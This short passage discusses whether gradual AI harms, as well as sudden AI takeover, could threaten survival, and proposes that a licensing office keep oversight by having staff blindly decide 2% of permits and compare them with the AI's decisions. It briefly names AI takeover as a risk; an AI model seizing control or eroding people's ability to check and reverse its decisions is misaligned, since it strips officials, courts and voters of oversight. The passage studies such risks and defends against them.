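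Writers disagree about whether gradual harm from AI could threaten humanity's survival. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh counts both a sudden AI takeover and a gradual build-up of threats that wears down political and economic institutions as risks to survival. Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual harms such as concentrated power and democratic decline more seriously than takeover, but think them unlikely to threaten survival. For a licensing office, the answer depends on whether people could still take the work back from AI. The harm stays limited if officials, courts and voters can find and reverse bad decisions, which gets harder with each task that the staff can no longer do.

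An agency can keep its ability to check an AI's decisions with fairly little staff time. If it approves 400 permits a month, its staff could decide 2% of them without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the results. At the 14 hours per application in the Environmental Protection Agency's staffing example, that would take 112 hours a month, about two thirds of one employee's time.
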